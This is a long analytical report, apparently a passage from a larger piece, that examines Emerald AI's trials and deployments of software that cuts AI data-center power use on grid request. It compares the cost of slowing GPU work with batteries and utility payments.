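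The Chicago trial would be the most relevant for landlords and for cloud companies whose customers don't share details of their computing jobs. Until its results are public, they have little evidence that Conductor can cut power without that information.

### Moving requests from Virginia to Illinois

More is known about the second trial involving Chicago, which took place in the winter of 2025–26. Williams and colleagues used two identically configured 60 kW Oracle clusters with 80 H100s each, one in Chicago and one in Ashburn, Virginia. Both ran Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available Alibaba language model that fits on a single chip.

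The team put a constant load on both clusters and then limited every chip in Ashburn to 375 watts, a little over half the 700 watts that an H100 can normally draw. The Ashburn cluster reduced its power over 15 minutes and stayed at the lower limit for three hours. As Ashburn produced fewer tokens per second, the load balancer sent more of the requests to Chicago, which made up the difference. Chicago's power use rose by 3.1 kW.

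The researchers also measured the delay before the first token, or how long a user waits for an answer to start appearing. In Ashburn, the average delay rose by about 30 milliseconds, too little for a person to notice, and stayed higher throughout the event. In Chicago, the delay jumped when the extra requests arrived but soon fell after the cluster brought more chips into service.

Some lasting delay in Ashburn is probably unavoidable with this method. The load balancer moves requests away from a site because it has become slower, so if Ashburn recovered its full speed, the requests would start to return.

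Williams and colleagues chart Ashburn's power use but don't state how much it fell. The cap limited the 80 chips to 30 kW in total, but chips that generate text often draw far less than their maximum, so the cap alone doesn't show how much power use fell. Ashburn's power use probably fell by more than the 3.1 kW that Chicago's rose, because chips usually do more work per watt under a cap.

The benefit to the grid depends on where the shortage is. Dominion Energy, which serves Ashburn, and ComEd, which serves Chicago, are both part of the power system that PJM operates. Moving requests from Ashburn to Chicago can relieve crowded lines in Northern Virginia. But if PJM as a whole is short of power, the extra 3.1 kW used in Chicago adds to the same shortage, so the grid gains only the difference between Ashburn's reduction and Chicago's increase.

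### Live traffic without live users

Williams and colleagues write in their introduction that the team moved 10% of "live inference traffic" out of Virginia during a winter peak on Dominion's system. They later explain that AIPerf, an Nvidia benchmarking tool, generated the requests to simulate users. The traffic was live in that the model answered requests as they arrived, but none of the requests came from customers.

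The experiment is still good evidence that the basic mechanism works, because requests moved several hundred miles and both sites kept answering. The power readings are also fairly solid, since the team measured the chips' power every five seconds and checked it against minute-by-minute readings from Oracle's racks.

Real traffic would be harder to move than the constant load in the trial. Demand for a chatbot rises and falls during the day, and two American sites may well be busy at the same time, whereas Chicago had spare chips during the trial. At the same ratio, a 50 MW site that moved a tenth of its requests would need about 2.6 MW of spare power elsewhere, and idle chips to use it.

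Long conversations are another difficulty. A server often keeps a processed copy of the conversation in memory to answer the next question quickly. If that question goes to another city, the server there may have to process the whole conversation again, which takes time and electricity. Williams and colleagues don't report how the system handled this, or whether the simulated requests included long conversations.

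The delay before the first token is also only part of a user's wait. If a chatbot normally takes 10 seconds to write a long answer and a power cap makes it write 10% more slowly, the answer takes about 1.1 seconds longer, which matters far more than 30 milliseconds. The team evaluated the total time for each request, but Williams and colleagues give no figure for it. They also report only the average delay for the first token, which could hide much longer waits for a few users.

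Sivaram had been waiting for EPRI to validate these results before sharing them. Of the paper's 18 authors, 13 work for Emerald AI and one, Frank Sharp, works for EPRI. EPRI's name is therefore on the paper, but Williams and colleagues don't describe a separate check of the data.

### Ice, heat and high prices in Oregon

The Oregon trial, which Emerald AI announced in March 2026, took place in Hillsboro, near Portland. It used 144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, drawing about 250 kW, according to David Roberts on Volts. That is nearly twice what the London cluster drew. The local utility, Portland General Electric, sent instructions based on several kinds of trouble on the grid.

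The smallest cut Emerald AI reports was 20%, during a freezing-rain test in which falling overnight temperatures increased the demand for heating. A longer test replayed the heat dome of June 2021, when Portland reached 116°F. The cluster cut its power by at least 25% for six hours or more on each of three consecutive days.

Repeated cuts delay jobs more than a single cut because unfinished work can pile up. If speed falls by the same percentage as power, a cluster loses an hour and a half of full-speed work during a six-hour, 25% cut. To catch up before the next day's cut, it would have to do about 8% more work than usual in each of the other 18 hours. A cluster with some idle chips could manage that, but a full one would fall further behind each day.

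The replay left out one of the main difficulties of a real heat wave, which is that a data center's cooling equipment works hardest just when the utility wants the site to use less power. The trial was over by mid-March, so it probably took place in cool weather. At 116°F, slowing the chips by the same amount might save a smaller share of the site's total power.

In another test, the cluster kept its power use down for a 24-hour emergency, more than twice as long as the longest cut in London. That just reaches the threshold for the two classes in EPRI's framework that require responses of more than 24 hours. But Emerald AI doesn't give the size of the cut, and holding power 5% below normal for a day would be much easier than holding it 25% below.

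The cluster also responded to real electricity prices from California's grid operator, CAISO. This shows that Conductor can adjust power use to electricity prices, but not that doing so would save money overall, since idle GPU time costs far more than the electricity it saves.

The jobs in Oregon were probably test jobs like those in Phoenix and London, chosen this time by Nvidia, an investor in Emerald AI. In its March announcement, Emerald AI called them "realistic" and said that Nvidia had defined them. ERCOT's *Increasing Compute Density Agentic and Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slide presentation from May, refers less carefully to "real workloads", as do Emerald AI's June slides.

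### Lost nodes and crowded networks

Emerald AI also published a report on what went wrong in Oregon. On Volts, Roberts asked Sivaram about the faults it described. One was that Conductor couldn't reach, measure or control some of the nodes, so it had to count them as drawing full power.

This assumption is sensible, since a node that never receives an instruction may well carry on at full power. But it can mean much deeper cuts for the other nodes. Suppose a cluster has to cut its power by 25% and a tenth of its nodes are unreachable. If Conductor can slow all the others, they must cut their power by about 28%. If only half the nodes were flexible, and the unreachable ones were all in that half, the cut for the remaining flexible nodes rises from 50% to about 63%. Some jobs might then slow down more than their owners had agreed to.

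Sivaram replied that GPU nodes "go down all the time" and that some report the wrong readings. He attributed this more to installation mistakes or problems with the building's power equipment than to Nvidia's chips. Conductor builds in a margin for such failures. At a larger site, the share of failed nodes should be steadier as long as they fail independently. But a broken network switch could cut off hundreds of nodes at once, which no ordinary margin would cover.

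The second fault was congestion on the control network. To make a large cut in power use, Conductor had to message many nodes at once, and the traffic delayed the messages. The problem could be worse at the planned site in Manassas, which will have about 170 times as many chips as the Oregon cluster. Emerald AI could reduce the traffic by sending one instruction to each group of servers and having a local program pass it on. The local programs would then need a safe fallback if they lost contact with Conductor.

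Roberts also said Emerald AI had acknowledged that nobody measured the changes in the jobs' throughput, delay or completion time, though Nvidia had attested that their performance was acceptable. Sivaram answered that the company had measured performance "in very great and meticulous detail". He cited the London trial and the one between Virginia and Chicago, but gave no figures for Oregon.

The Oregon trial provides some evidence that Conductor can keep power down for a day, but very little about how this affects the people whose jobs it slows. A cluster can meet almost any power target if it is allowed to do less work, so meeting the target doesn't show how much work it still does. Nvidia's account is weak evidence of the effect on users, because Nvidia also chose the jobs.

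One trial had power readings only every 15 minutes, though Sivaram would have expected them every second or every 30 seconds. He didn't say which trial it was. If a utility gives a data center 15 minutes to reduce its power use, as the Arizona utilities did, the first new reading might not arrive until the reduction is due.

The trial was probably the one in Chicago or Oregon, because the London and Virginia–Illinois teams had rack readings at least once a minute and the Phoenix team used the chips' own sensors. Chicago seems more likely, though this is a guess, because software that can't get data from inside the servers may have to rely on an outside meter.

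### The trials compared

| Place | Date | Chips | Power of cluster | Largest cut | Longest cut | Who set the targets | Who measured the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | May 2025 | 256 A100 | Up to about 102 kW, chips only | 25% | 3 hours | The trial team, following the requirements of two utilities | The team, from the chips' sensors; Oracle supplied data |
| Chicago | Probably by October 2025 | 80 H100 | Probably about 60 kW | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
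| London | December 2025 | 96 B300 | About 130 kW | 40% | Just over 10 hours | National Grid and EPRI | Emerald AI, from the chips' sensors; Nebius, from rack meters |
| Ashburn and Chicago | Winter 2025–26 | 160 H100 | 60 kW at each site | Not stated; chips in Ashburn capped at 375 watts | 3 hours | The trial team | The team, from the chips' sensors; Oracle, from rack meters |
| Hillsboro | Announced March 2026 | 144 GB300 | About 250 kW | At least 25% | 24 hours | Portland General Electric | Not published |

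The power figure for the first Chicago trial is based on the assumption that its 80 chips drew about as much power as the 80 H100s in the later trial. All the clusters together would still have drawn well under 1 MW.

The London trial is still the strongest test of control among the five, because outsiders sent some of the targets without warning. Portland General Electric also sent the instructions in Oregon, but no measurements have been published, so readers have to rely on Emerald AI's account of how closely the cluster followed them. None of the published results includes a reading from the meter where a whole data center connects to the grid.

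The deepest published cut was in London, the longest was in Oregon, and the Phoenix trial used the most chips, so the trials also don't form a steady progression in size or difficulty. Emerald AI has not reported a trial that combined a 40% cut with a 24-hour event, or one that achieved either without Conductor having information about the jobs.

### The sixth trial

On Volts in August 2026, Sivaram counted five demonstrations. In a September article for Fortune, he wrote that Emerald AI and Nvidia had completed "six global demonstrations", but he didn't list them. Emerald AI labels the 96 MW site in Manassas "D6" on a map in its June slides, but that site can't be the sixth because he wrote in the same article that it would open later in the year.

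The most likely candidate for the sixth demonstration is in Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia describes a pilot with Emerald AI and Silicon Valley Power to make one of Nvidia's own data centers flexible. In August, Sivaram also told Roberts that Conductor was already controlling a whole data center of several megawatts, which may be the same site. He called that a commercial deployment and said the company had left the demonstration phase, so the sixth demonstration may be a deployment that he had previously counted separately.

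The sixth trial could also be one of the six additional projects in the United States and Europe that EPRI announced for its program in February 2026. Emerald AI includes the trial in its count but doesn't seem to have publicly identified it or published results under that name, so it adds no evidence for now.

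## Is the software in commercial use?

By August 2026, Conductor was controlling the power of a whole data center in California, according to Emerald AI. The company has not said that its software is running in any other full building. Its largest project, in Manassas, Virginia, missed its first planned opening date, and there was no sign by early December 2026 that it had opened.

| Project | Size | Stage in early December 2026 | Published measurements |
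|---|---|---|---|
| Whole data center in California | Several megawatts | Running since August or earlier | None, though Sivaram has described some events |
| Silicon Valley Power's connection program | Not published | Launched, with a pilot at an Nvidia data center | None |
| Manassas, Virginia | 96 MW | No opening announced | None |
| Data centers with on-site power, with six energy companies | Not published | Announced in March 2026 | None |
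| Small data centers at substations | About 5 to 20 MW each | Research project | None |

### The first whole building

On Volts, Sivaram said the California deployment was one or two orders of magnitude larger than the 250 kW trial in Oregon, which would make it between 2.5 and 25 MW. He said that the first time the utility asked the building to use less power, its power fell as planned but briefly rose back above the utility's limit partway through the event. Sivaram said the team fixed the problem, but he didn't explain the fault or the repair.

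The building later went through a 24-hour event meant to show that it could keep its power use low while a utility repaired a failed substation. Two nights before the interview, it also reduced its power use at the peak of the "duck curve", the daily pattern of California's electricity demand minus solar power. That remaining demand falls at midday and climbs steeply as the sun sets.

Sivaram didn't say how large any of these cuts were, or how far and for how long the power exceeded the limit. The overshoot appears to be the first missed target that Emerald AI has publicly described, after it met every target in Phoenix and London. A short overshoot does little harm during an evening peak, but even a small percentage of a whole building's power can be a large amount. If a 5 MW site had to drop to 3.75 MW and went 5% over, the excess would be about 190 kW, more than the entire London cluster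 used.

Emerald AI's software probably covered the whole California data center, which used somewhat less power. Pulse 2.0 reports that the company deployed its technology across an entire data center. SiliconANGLE probably means the same thing when it reports that the data center "flexed its entire load", though the phrase sounds like a complete shutdown.

Sivaram did not name the site or the customer, but the building is probably an Nvidia data center in Santa Clara. In April 2026, the City of Santa Clara's *Silicon Valley Power and Emerald AI Launch Pilot* (2026) announced a pilot at a "commercial, multi-megawatt scale" in a data center where Nvidia runs AI work. The size, state and utility arrangement all match. If so, Emerald AI's first commercial site belongs to Nvidia, one of its investors.

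It is also unclear how commercial the deployment is. The city calls it a pilot and uses "commercial" to describe its size. On its page about Emerald AI, NVIDIA mentions the Santa Clara pilot and then calls large-scale commercial deployment "the next step". Sivaram says the company has already entered its commercial phase. None of them says whether anyone is paying for the software at this site, or how much.

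### What Silicon Valley Power offers

Silicon Valley Power is Santa Clara's city-owned utility. Its peak demand is 746 MW, and its area of about 19 square miles has 58 data centers, according to *AI Energy Impacts*, a presentation by the utility's director, Nico Procos (2026). The Next Web reports that Procos said customers have already claimed all of the utility's spare capacity.

Procos also wants a better way to handle emergencies. In The Silicon Valley Voice's *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand*, he says that when a transmission line fails, the utility can disconnect a feeder, a circuit that may supply three or four data centers. That might cut 200 MW when the utility needs to cut only 50 MW, and an employee often has to drive to the substation to do it. With flexible data centers, the utility's operators could instead ask for only the reduction they need.

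Procos gives the example of a hot July day when a power plant fails and the utility needs a 100 MW reduction. Data centers use 60% of the utility's electricity. If their share is the same at the peak, they draw about 450 MW, so a 100 MW reduction would be 22% of their demand. Even if each cut its power by 25%, as in Phoenix, nearly every data center in the city would have to take part, including those that don't run AI. Sivaram considers many older data centers, which run mixed cloud computing tasks, poor candidates for flexibility.

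The utility's Flexible Load Interconnection Program is voluntary. A data center operator that joins agrees to reduce power use when the utility asks, and in return can get a larger or earlier connection. Mansi Shah, Emerald AI's head of product, says in Construction Dive that in such agreements the utility sets the largest cut it may request, the minimum notice, how long a cut can last and how often it can request one. The operator sets a minimum power level to protect critical jobs and equipment.

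Neither the utility nor Emerald AI appears to have published those numbers for Santa Clara or said how much extra power any customer has received. Sivaram used a data center that goes from 50 MW to 75 MW as an illustration, and he did not say the utility had signed such a contract. The City of Santa Clara says the pilot will help the utility plan for "bringing forward phased energization". A large data center often receives its power in stages as it fills with equipment, so the pilot may help later stages arrive sooner.

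Procos sees the software as a way to "bridge the gap" until new equipment is ready, and doesn't expect it to change the utility's long-term construction plans. A temporary fix is a smaller benefit than avoiding the construction, but it could still be valuable to a data center that would otherwise wait years.

### Who can turn the power off

During the pilot's first phase, the utility will send signals for simulated events, such as a forecast heat wave or a lightning strike, and see in real time whether the data center's load falls. Emerald AI's software sends the utility a report on how well the site complied, and DCVC says the software keeps a data trail that others can audit.

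The utility's own measurement of the load is the more important check, because Emerald AI's reports partly assess its own product. The data center may also be Emerald AI's customer, which gives the company another reason to report success. A meter that the utility reads itself avoids this conflict of interest, and it would also include the power used for cooling.

Procos says Emerald AI's software has no direct connection to the utility's systems or equipment. The city says the utility will use Emerald AI software to order cuts in power use, so this software presumably runs separately from the systems that control the local grid. This separation should make it harder for someone who breaks into Conductor to reach the utility's switches.

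If the data center doesn't respond, the utility wants to be able to disconnect it. Chris Karwick, Silicon Valley Power's chief operating officer, told Construction Dive that the utility must have complete control of the circuit breaker supplying any data center whose operator wants a faster connection and additional capacity. He called this "non-negotiable" and said it would be part of the connection agreement.

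Control of the breaker makes the promise much easier for the utility to trust, but it undermines part of what Shah offers data centers. She says the software will never violate their limits, but an open breaker cuts power to everything, including critical jobs. Fortune (2026) describes Emerald AI as aiming for faster connections with 99.999% reliability, which allows only about five minutes of interruption a year. A single use of the breaker could exceed that unless batteries or generators took over.

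EPRI's Anuja Ratnayake says data centers find this kind of control very hard to accept. A sudden loss of power could put sensitive hardware at risk, and a very large site that disconnected all at once could cause new problems for the grid. But utilities have learned from earlier demand response programs that they can't always rely on voluntary cuts. As of mid-2026, the industry had no standard binding agreement on this.

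Steven Carlini of Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment for data centers, doubts that operators want to slow their work at all. But he thinks they would accept running 80% of a data center if the alternative was running none of it. Santa Clara is a good place to test this because its utility has no spare capacity and can credibly offer that choice.

### Manassas since October 2025

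Nvidia, Emerald AI, Digital Realty, EPRI and PJM announced the 96 MW Manassas project on October 29, 2025, under the name Aurora AI Factory. It has since been called Nvidia's AI Factory Research Center or the Vera Rubin AI Research Factory.

Magazine Industry USA's *Digital Realty Advances AI Infrastructure Innovation* says the research center, on the campus of its landlord, Digital Realty, will also support Nvidia's work on a standard design for AI data centers and on digital twins, detailed software models engineers can use to test a design. EPRI, PJM and the utility Dominion Energy are helping test how the site responds to the grid.

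Nvidia is also leading work on a certification for flexible data centers with Emerald AI, EPRI and PJM, according to Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025). Manassas is supposed to be the first site that meets it. Nvidia and Emerald AI are therefore helping to define a flexible data center while hoping to sell them. The standard is more credible because EPRI and PJM are involved, especially if they can insist on requirements that are difficult for the first site to meet.

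Latitude Media describes the larger aim as "connect and manage", in which a data center connects before the utility has finished upgrading the network and reduces its power use when necessary. The partners don't appear to have said whether Manassas got its connection sooner this way. If it would have received the same 96 MW anyway, the project can show that a large site can adjust its power use, but not that a utility will give it more power for doing so.

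The opening has been delayed. In October 2025, S&P Global reported that the site would open in the first half of 2026. By March 2026, Nvidia and Emerald AI expected to deploy the system there later in the year, according to DIGITIMES. Construction Dive gave late 2026, and in August SiliconANGLE still reported that it would come online "later this year".

In early December 2026, the project was at least five months behind its original schedule. The companies haven't given a clear public reason. Large construction projects often run late, and a delay in the building or the chips wouldn't be evidence against Conductor. Because of the delay, though, the most important test of the software at scale hasn't produced any results yet.

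### From 250 kilowatts to 96 megawatts

Manassas will be about 740 times as large as the London cluster and 384 times as large as the one in Oregon. It will be only four to 38 times as large as the California building, if Sivaram's description of that building's size is right.

A 25% cut at Manassas would remove 24 MW. If the site had 15 minutes, as in Phoenix, it would have to shed 1.6 MW every minute, or the power of about 12 London clusters. Dominion might also want to limit how quickly the power changes, because a site that sheds 29 MW in 40 seconds could disturb the local voltage, while a cluster that sheds 40 kW in that time has no noticeable effect on the grid.

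The Manassas site will also have far more nodes. At eight GPUs per node, as in Phoenix, its 25,000 or so GPUs would fill about 3,100 nodes, compared with 32 in the first trial. If 1% of nodes were out of contact at any time, Manassas would be missing about 31, whereas Phoenix would usually have been missing none. Conductor could compensate fairly easily, because the remaining nodes would need to cut their power by 25.3% instead of 25%.

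Cooling may be harder. If it and other equipment drew a steady 16 MW, Conductor would have to cut computing by 30% to reduce the site's total by 25%. Cooling can also draw more power during an event, for example if the afternoon gets hotter, and push the building back above its limit even when the chips' power use is at the level Conductor set. This could have caused the lapse in California, although Sivaram didn't say so.

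Manassas should be easier than an ordinary commercial site in one respect, because Nvidia will probably control most of the work there and can decide which jobs to delay without negotiating with hundreds of customers. The same is true of its data center in Santa Clara. Success at both would be good evidence that Conductor can control a large data center, but weaker evidence that a cloud company could persuade enough of its customers to accept slower jobs.

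### Plans with power producers and substations

Emerald AI's agreement with power producers concerns data centers that have their own generation. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA and Emerald AI collaborate with U.S. energy firms* explains that generators and batteries beside a data center would supply "bridge power" until the center's full grid connection was ready. Conductor would then coordinate this equipment with the computing jobs.

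Many data center developers already build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. DIGITIMES reports that Nvidia and Emerald AI consider it wasteful to keep those plants isolated from the grid. Once connected, the plants could supply the data center during a shortage, or send power to other customers when the data center doesn't need it. The partners intend to use this model in future projects, so it doesn't yet add to the computing that Conductor controls.

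A separate research project with EPRI, Nvidia and Prologis, a large owner of warehouses, would spread computing over several small sites. Many local substations have 5 to 20 MW to spare, which is too little for a large AI data center. Sivaram gave the example of a substation that can usually supply 18 MW but occasionally only 2 MW. When the supply dropped, Conductor would slow the work there or move it to another site in the group. A cut from 18 MW to 2 MW is much deeper than any in the published trials, so the project would rely heavily on spare chips at the other sites.

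### Who pays Emerald AI

Sivaram told David Roberts on Volts that Emerald AI signs contracts with utilities, data center operators, AI companies and cloud companies. Data centers and cloud companies would use Conductor to manage their jobs and on-site equipment, while utilities would use the company's software to request cuts in power use and track the response.

Isaac Barrow of Portland General Electric, the utility in the Oregon trial, agrees with Sivaram that demand response payments are a weak incentive for AI data centers. He thinks an agreement that offers a faster grid connection could persuade more of them to be flexible. Emerald AI's sales therefore depend on utilities making that offer, which few have done so far.

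Silicon Valley Power is the clearest example of a named utility using Emerald AI's software, though the city didn't say in its announcement what the utility pays. In August, investors said that the company had customers among utilities, AI companies and data center operators, and that more large deployments were due by the end of the year, but they didn't name the customers. Emerald AI doesn't appear to have published its prices, its revenue or the number of megawatts under contract.

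Emerald AI might need roughly 60 customers like the one in Sivaram's example to reach annual revenue of $105 million, a tenth of its August valuation. The extra 25 MW in that example could power about 6,500 GPUs, which would bring in about $170 million a year if each rented for an assumed $3 an hour all year. If Emerald AI received 1% of that, it would earn $1.7 million a year per customer. Sixty such customers would represent 1,500 MW of additional power, nearly 16 times the capacity of Manassas. A larger fee would reduce the number of customers needed, but competition would lower the fee.

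It is also unknown what a failure would cost Emerald AI. Sivaram said a data center that ignores a request might pay a penalty, or lose its connection after two or three failures. He said contracts would decide who was liable, but did not say whether Emerald AI would compensate a data center if Conductor caused the failure. A customer would probably want to know this before giving a utility control of its breaker.

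## What does slowing AI work cost, and would batteries do better?

One megawatt of grid connection supports about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, including their servers and cooling, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to an index of actual rentals reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An operator that switches off a megawatt of H100s for an hour therefore loses computing worth about $2,100.

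Other price measures give higher figures. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows $2.82 for the H100, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $3.92 in November. Newer chips earn much more. The B300s in London drew about 1.35 kW each, so a megawatt would run about 740 of them, not counting cooling.

| Chip and type of price | Price per chip-hour | Computing per megawatt-hour |
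|---|---|---|
| H100, actual rentals | $2.74 | $2,100 |
| H100, advertised, no commitment | $3.92 | $3,000 |
| B300, advertised, reserved in advance | $5.02 | $3,700 |
| B300, advertised, no commitment | $9.32 | $6,900 |

Newkirk and colleagues put grid electricity at $55 per megawatt-hour in Houston and $185 in southeastern California. At the actual rental price, an H100's computing is worth about 38 times as much as the electricity it uses in Houston, and 11 times as much in southeastern California. Sivaram's ratio of a hundred to one is about right for the newest chips running on cheap power, but too high for H100s.

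These figures treat the work as lost for good. A power cap usually reduces a job's speed by a smaller percentage than its power, and a job that catches up later on spare chips may lose almost nothing. But a company racing to finish its own model may value the time at more than the rental price.

### Why payments rarely persuade

Grid operators pay far less than this. *Sustainable Grid through Distributed Data Centers* (2025) lists California's average 2022 prices for four kinds of reserve, which ranged from about $2 to $23 per megawatt-hour. Operators generally pay for each hour a supplier stands ready, even if no emergency comes. A full year of "spinning" reserve at $8.51 an hour would bring in only about $75,000 per megawatt, compared with about $18 million for a megawatt of H100s.

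Capacity markets, which pay power plants and flexible customers to be available in a future year, pay more. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that its auction for 2028–29 had secured 138,318 MW. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that the price hit its cap. At an assumed $330 per megawatt per day, about the level of the cap in PJM's two previous auctions, a data center would receive about $120,000 a year for each megawatt it promised to cut.

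That payment could cover the computing lost during about 57 hours of cuts a year. But it adds only about 0.7% to what the chips already earn, a small reward for letting a utility interrupt the work. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy told Howland that the auction showed the current system fails to stimulate demand response, even with the price at its cap.

On Volts, Sivaram described a Texas data center that would agree to cut its power only when electricity reached $2,000 per megawatt-hour, close to the value of the H100s' time.

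### What 25 extra megawatts earn

An earlier or larger grid connection changes the calculation because the operator gains computing for the whole year. In Sivaram's example of a site that goes from 50 MW to 75 MW, the extra 25 MW amounts to 219,000 megawatt-hours a year, or about $460 million of computing on some 19,000 H100s. (The Vera Rubin chips planned for Manassas use much more power each, so 25 MW would run only about 6,500 of them.)

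Suppose the utility makes the site return to 50 MW for 200 hours a year, more than twice the limit in EPRI's mildest flexibility class. The site would lose 5,000 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $10.5 million, or 2.3% of what it gained from one year of earlier access.

The $460 million is revenue, and the operator would still have to buy the chips, which would cost about $570 million at an assumed $30,000 each. The operator might also have been able to run them at another site. But even if only a tenth of the revenue were a net gain, that gain would be more than four times the cost of the cuts. The technical condition is harder to meet, because going from 75 MW to 50 MW is a one-third cut, deeper than the one in Phoenix.

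Newkirk and colleagues, who have no evident stake in Emerald AI, also conclude that speed matters more than the price of electricity. They compared a grid connection with off-grid gas plants and off-grid solar panels with batteries. In West Texas, their cheapest solar design supplies power at $270 per megawatt-hour, several times the price of grid power. But when they count the computing lost while waiting for power, solar is the cheapest option in 85% of the locations they modeled, because a developer can build it in two years. Their estimates of grid waits are rough because they used queues for new power plants as a proxy for data center queues.

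The study also supports accepting some interruptions. Having power for 99% of the year instead of 90% was worth the extra equipment in nearly every climate tested, but going to 99.9% was not worth it anywhere, based on the value of computing alone. An operator of a solar-powered site would therefore do better to lose all its power for up to 88 hours a year than to pay for 99.9% availability. Sivaram's site would lose a third of its power for 200 hours, which is equivalent to 67 hours without any.

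### The case for a battery

If faster access is worth this much, a developer can also afford expensive batteries. David Roberts told Sivaram that his first question about the company was why a site wouldn't use batteries instead. A site could switch to a battery when the grid was strained and switch back afterward, without slowing its computing. A meter would show exactly how much power the battery had supplied. Roberts also thought that most grid events would last two hours or less, so the software would be useful only for the rare longer ones.

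Sivaram replied that a utility might need a cut of four, eight or 16 hours, and pointed to the 24-hour event at the company's California site. He said it would be cheaper to buy a two-hour battery for part of the load and let flexible jobs cover the rest.

Roberts suggested that managing the computing gets no more expensive in the 24th hour of an event than in the third. That is true of running the software, but the operator loses more output with every hour the chips run slower. Most of a battery's cost comes up front, so each use costs less the more often the operator uses it. Slowing jobs needs little equipment but loses output every time, so it suits events that are long and rare.

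The table below shows the cost of covering the 25 MW cut entirely with batteries. It assumes an installed price of $250 per kilowatt-hour and uses the 13-year battery life and 7% annual cost of capital from Newkirk and colleagues. It leaves out maintenance, charging and any money the batteries could earn between events.

| Length of event | Purchase price | Cost per year | Cost per megawatt-hour at 200 hours of use a year | At 50 hours of use a year |
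|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $12.5 million | $1.5 million | $300 | $1,200 |
| 8 hours | $50 million | $6 million | $1,200 | $4,800 |
| 24 hours | $150 million | $18 million | $3,600 | $14,400 |

Losing a megawatt-hour of H100 computing costs about $2,100. A two-hour battery is cheaper in both columns, and an eight-hour battery is cheaper if the site uses it for more than about 114 hours a year. A 24-hour battery costs more than the lost H100 time in both columns, though with B300s at the reserved price it would roughly break even at 200 hours. If batteries cost half as much, all the dollar figures in the table would halve.

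Sivaram is therefore right that a battery's cost rises quickly with duration. But he and Roberts exaggerate when they call long-duration batteries prohibitively expensive. Even the 24-hour battery, at $18 million a year, would cost only about 4% of what the extra 25 MW could earn. A developer with no other way to get the power would pay that if it had space for the battery and could get it in time.

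### How long shortages last

Roberts's guess of two hours is reasonable for ordinary peaks. In the Duke University study behind the 100 GW estimate, the average cut lasted between 1.7 and 2.5 hours, depending on how much electricity the new data centers gave up over the year. The study simulated these cuts using past demand, and its lead author now advises Emerald AI. But if most cuts are short, that strengthens the case for batteries more than the case for Emerald AI's software.

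Other emergencies last much longer. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the grid operator ordered blackouts for nearly three days. A failed substation can take a day or more to repair. A planner who must prepare for such emergencies can't rely on their average length.

Sivaram's combination makes sense for events somewhat longer than the battery can cover. In a three-hour event, the two-hour battery in the table could supply about 17 MW throughout, so the jobs' power use would have to fall by only about 8 MW. In a 24-hour event, the same battery could supply about 2 MW, and nearly all of the reduction would have to come from the jobs.

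### Which jobs are cheaper to delay

Sivaram also argues that some work costs almost nothing to delay. He credits the idea to his investor Shayle Kann, who compared it to the "merit order" in electricity markets, where grid operators call on the cheapest power plants first. Sivaram applies the same reasoning to a data center, which would slow its most flexible jobs first, then use the battery, and slow its valuable jobs last.

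Ji, Crozier and Liska (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers*, put prices on such a list. The three Georgia Tech researchers simulated 400 GPUs running jobs from a queue. They raised the price of electricity for one hour and recorded what the scheduling software chose to delay:

| Action | Electricity price at which it was worth doing |
|---|---|
| Cooling the system in advance | $30 per megawatt-hour |
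| Moving small jobs that fill gaps in the schedule | $30–300 |
| Reordering or delaying other jobs | From $600, but mostly above $3,000 |

A two-hour battery at $300 per megawatt-hour would cost more than slowing the small jobs and less than slowing most of the others, much as Sivaram says. But only a little power can be saved cheaply by slowing jobs. In the main comparison, the scheduler cut power at the peak by about 5% at a cost of only 0.1% of revenue, although the average wait for a job to start rose from 1.4 to 3.2 hours. Sivaram's site needs a cut of 33%, so it would soon have to slow jobs that are expensive to slow.

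The simulation is also more restrictive than Emerald AI's trials in one respect: the scheduler could control only when jobs started. It couldn't cap a chip's power or pause a running job.

Even when delaying a job costs little, customers may want a discount for agreeing to it. Cloud companies already sell "spot" capacity, which they can take back at short notice, and Sarı found that it costs about 46% less than ordinary capacity. For an H100 at the advertised price, that discount is $1.80 an hour. Giving it all year on 25 MW of chips would cost the operator about $300 million, far more than even the 24-hour battery.

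Customers would probably accept a much smaller discount for 200 hours of interruptions than for interruptions at any time. But the discount would have to be less than one cent per chip-hour to cost less than the two-hour battery, and less than about 11 cents to cost less than the 24-hour battery. Few customers are likely to consider a new contract for a one-cent discount. The merit order argument is therefore strongest for work that is already interruptible, either because the operator sold it that way or because it is the operator's own work.

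### A two-hour battery in Hillsboro

Portland General Electric, the utility in Emerald AI's Oregon trial, has also tried a different approach in the same town, using planning software from GridCARE, a Silicon Valley startup, to find room on its grid for about 80 MW of additional data center load in 2026. T&D World's *Portland General Electric and GridCARE Advance Data Center Power Capacity in Oregon* reports that the utility hopes to supply more than 400 MW by 2029.

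GridCARE's software models the local grid hour by hour and looks for the cheapest combination of batteries, on-site generators and other flexible resources that would keep the grid within its limits. It doesn't control any chips. Amit Narayan, the company's chief executive, says this means analyzing more than 200,000 scenarios, whereas planners traditionally study one project and one scenario at a time. St. John reports in *Oregon utility tries out a faster, cheaper way to power data centers* that the utility then offered to move customers to the top of the queue if they were willing to be flexible. The others would have to wait for new transmission lines.

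Aligned Data Centers was the first to publicly accept. In late 2025, it announced a battery that could supply 31 MW for two hours, across the street from its Hillsboro data center. The battery would let Aligned expand years sooner than if it waited for the grid upgrade. Aligned hasn't said how many megawatts it will gain, and the 80 MW also depends on other projects.

Larry Bekkedahl, a senior vice president at the utility, says Hillsboro reaches its limits for only a few hours on perhaps five to 10 days a year. If Aligned used the battery for 20 hours a year, it would cost about $3,000 per megawatt-hour on the assumptions above, which is more than switching off H100s for those hours would cost.

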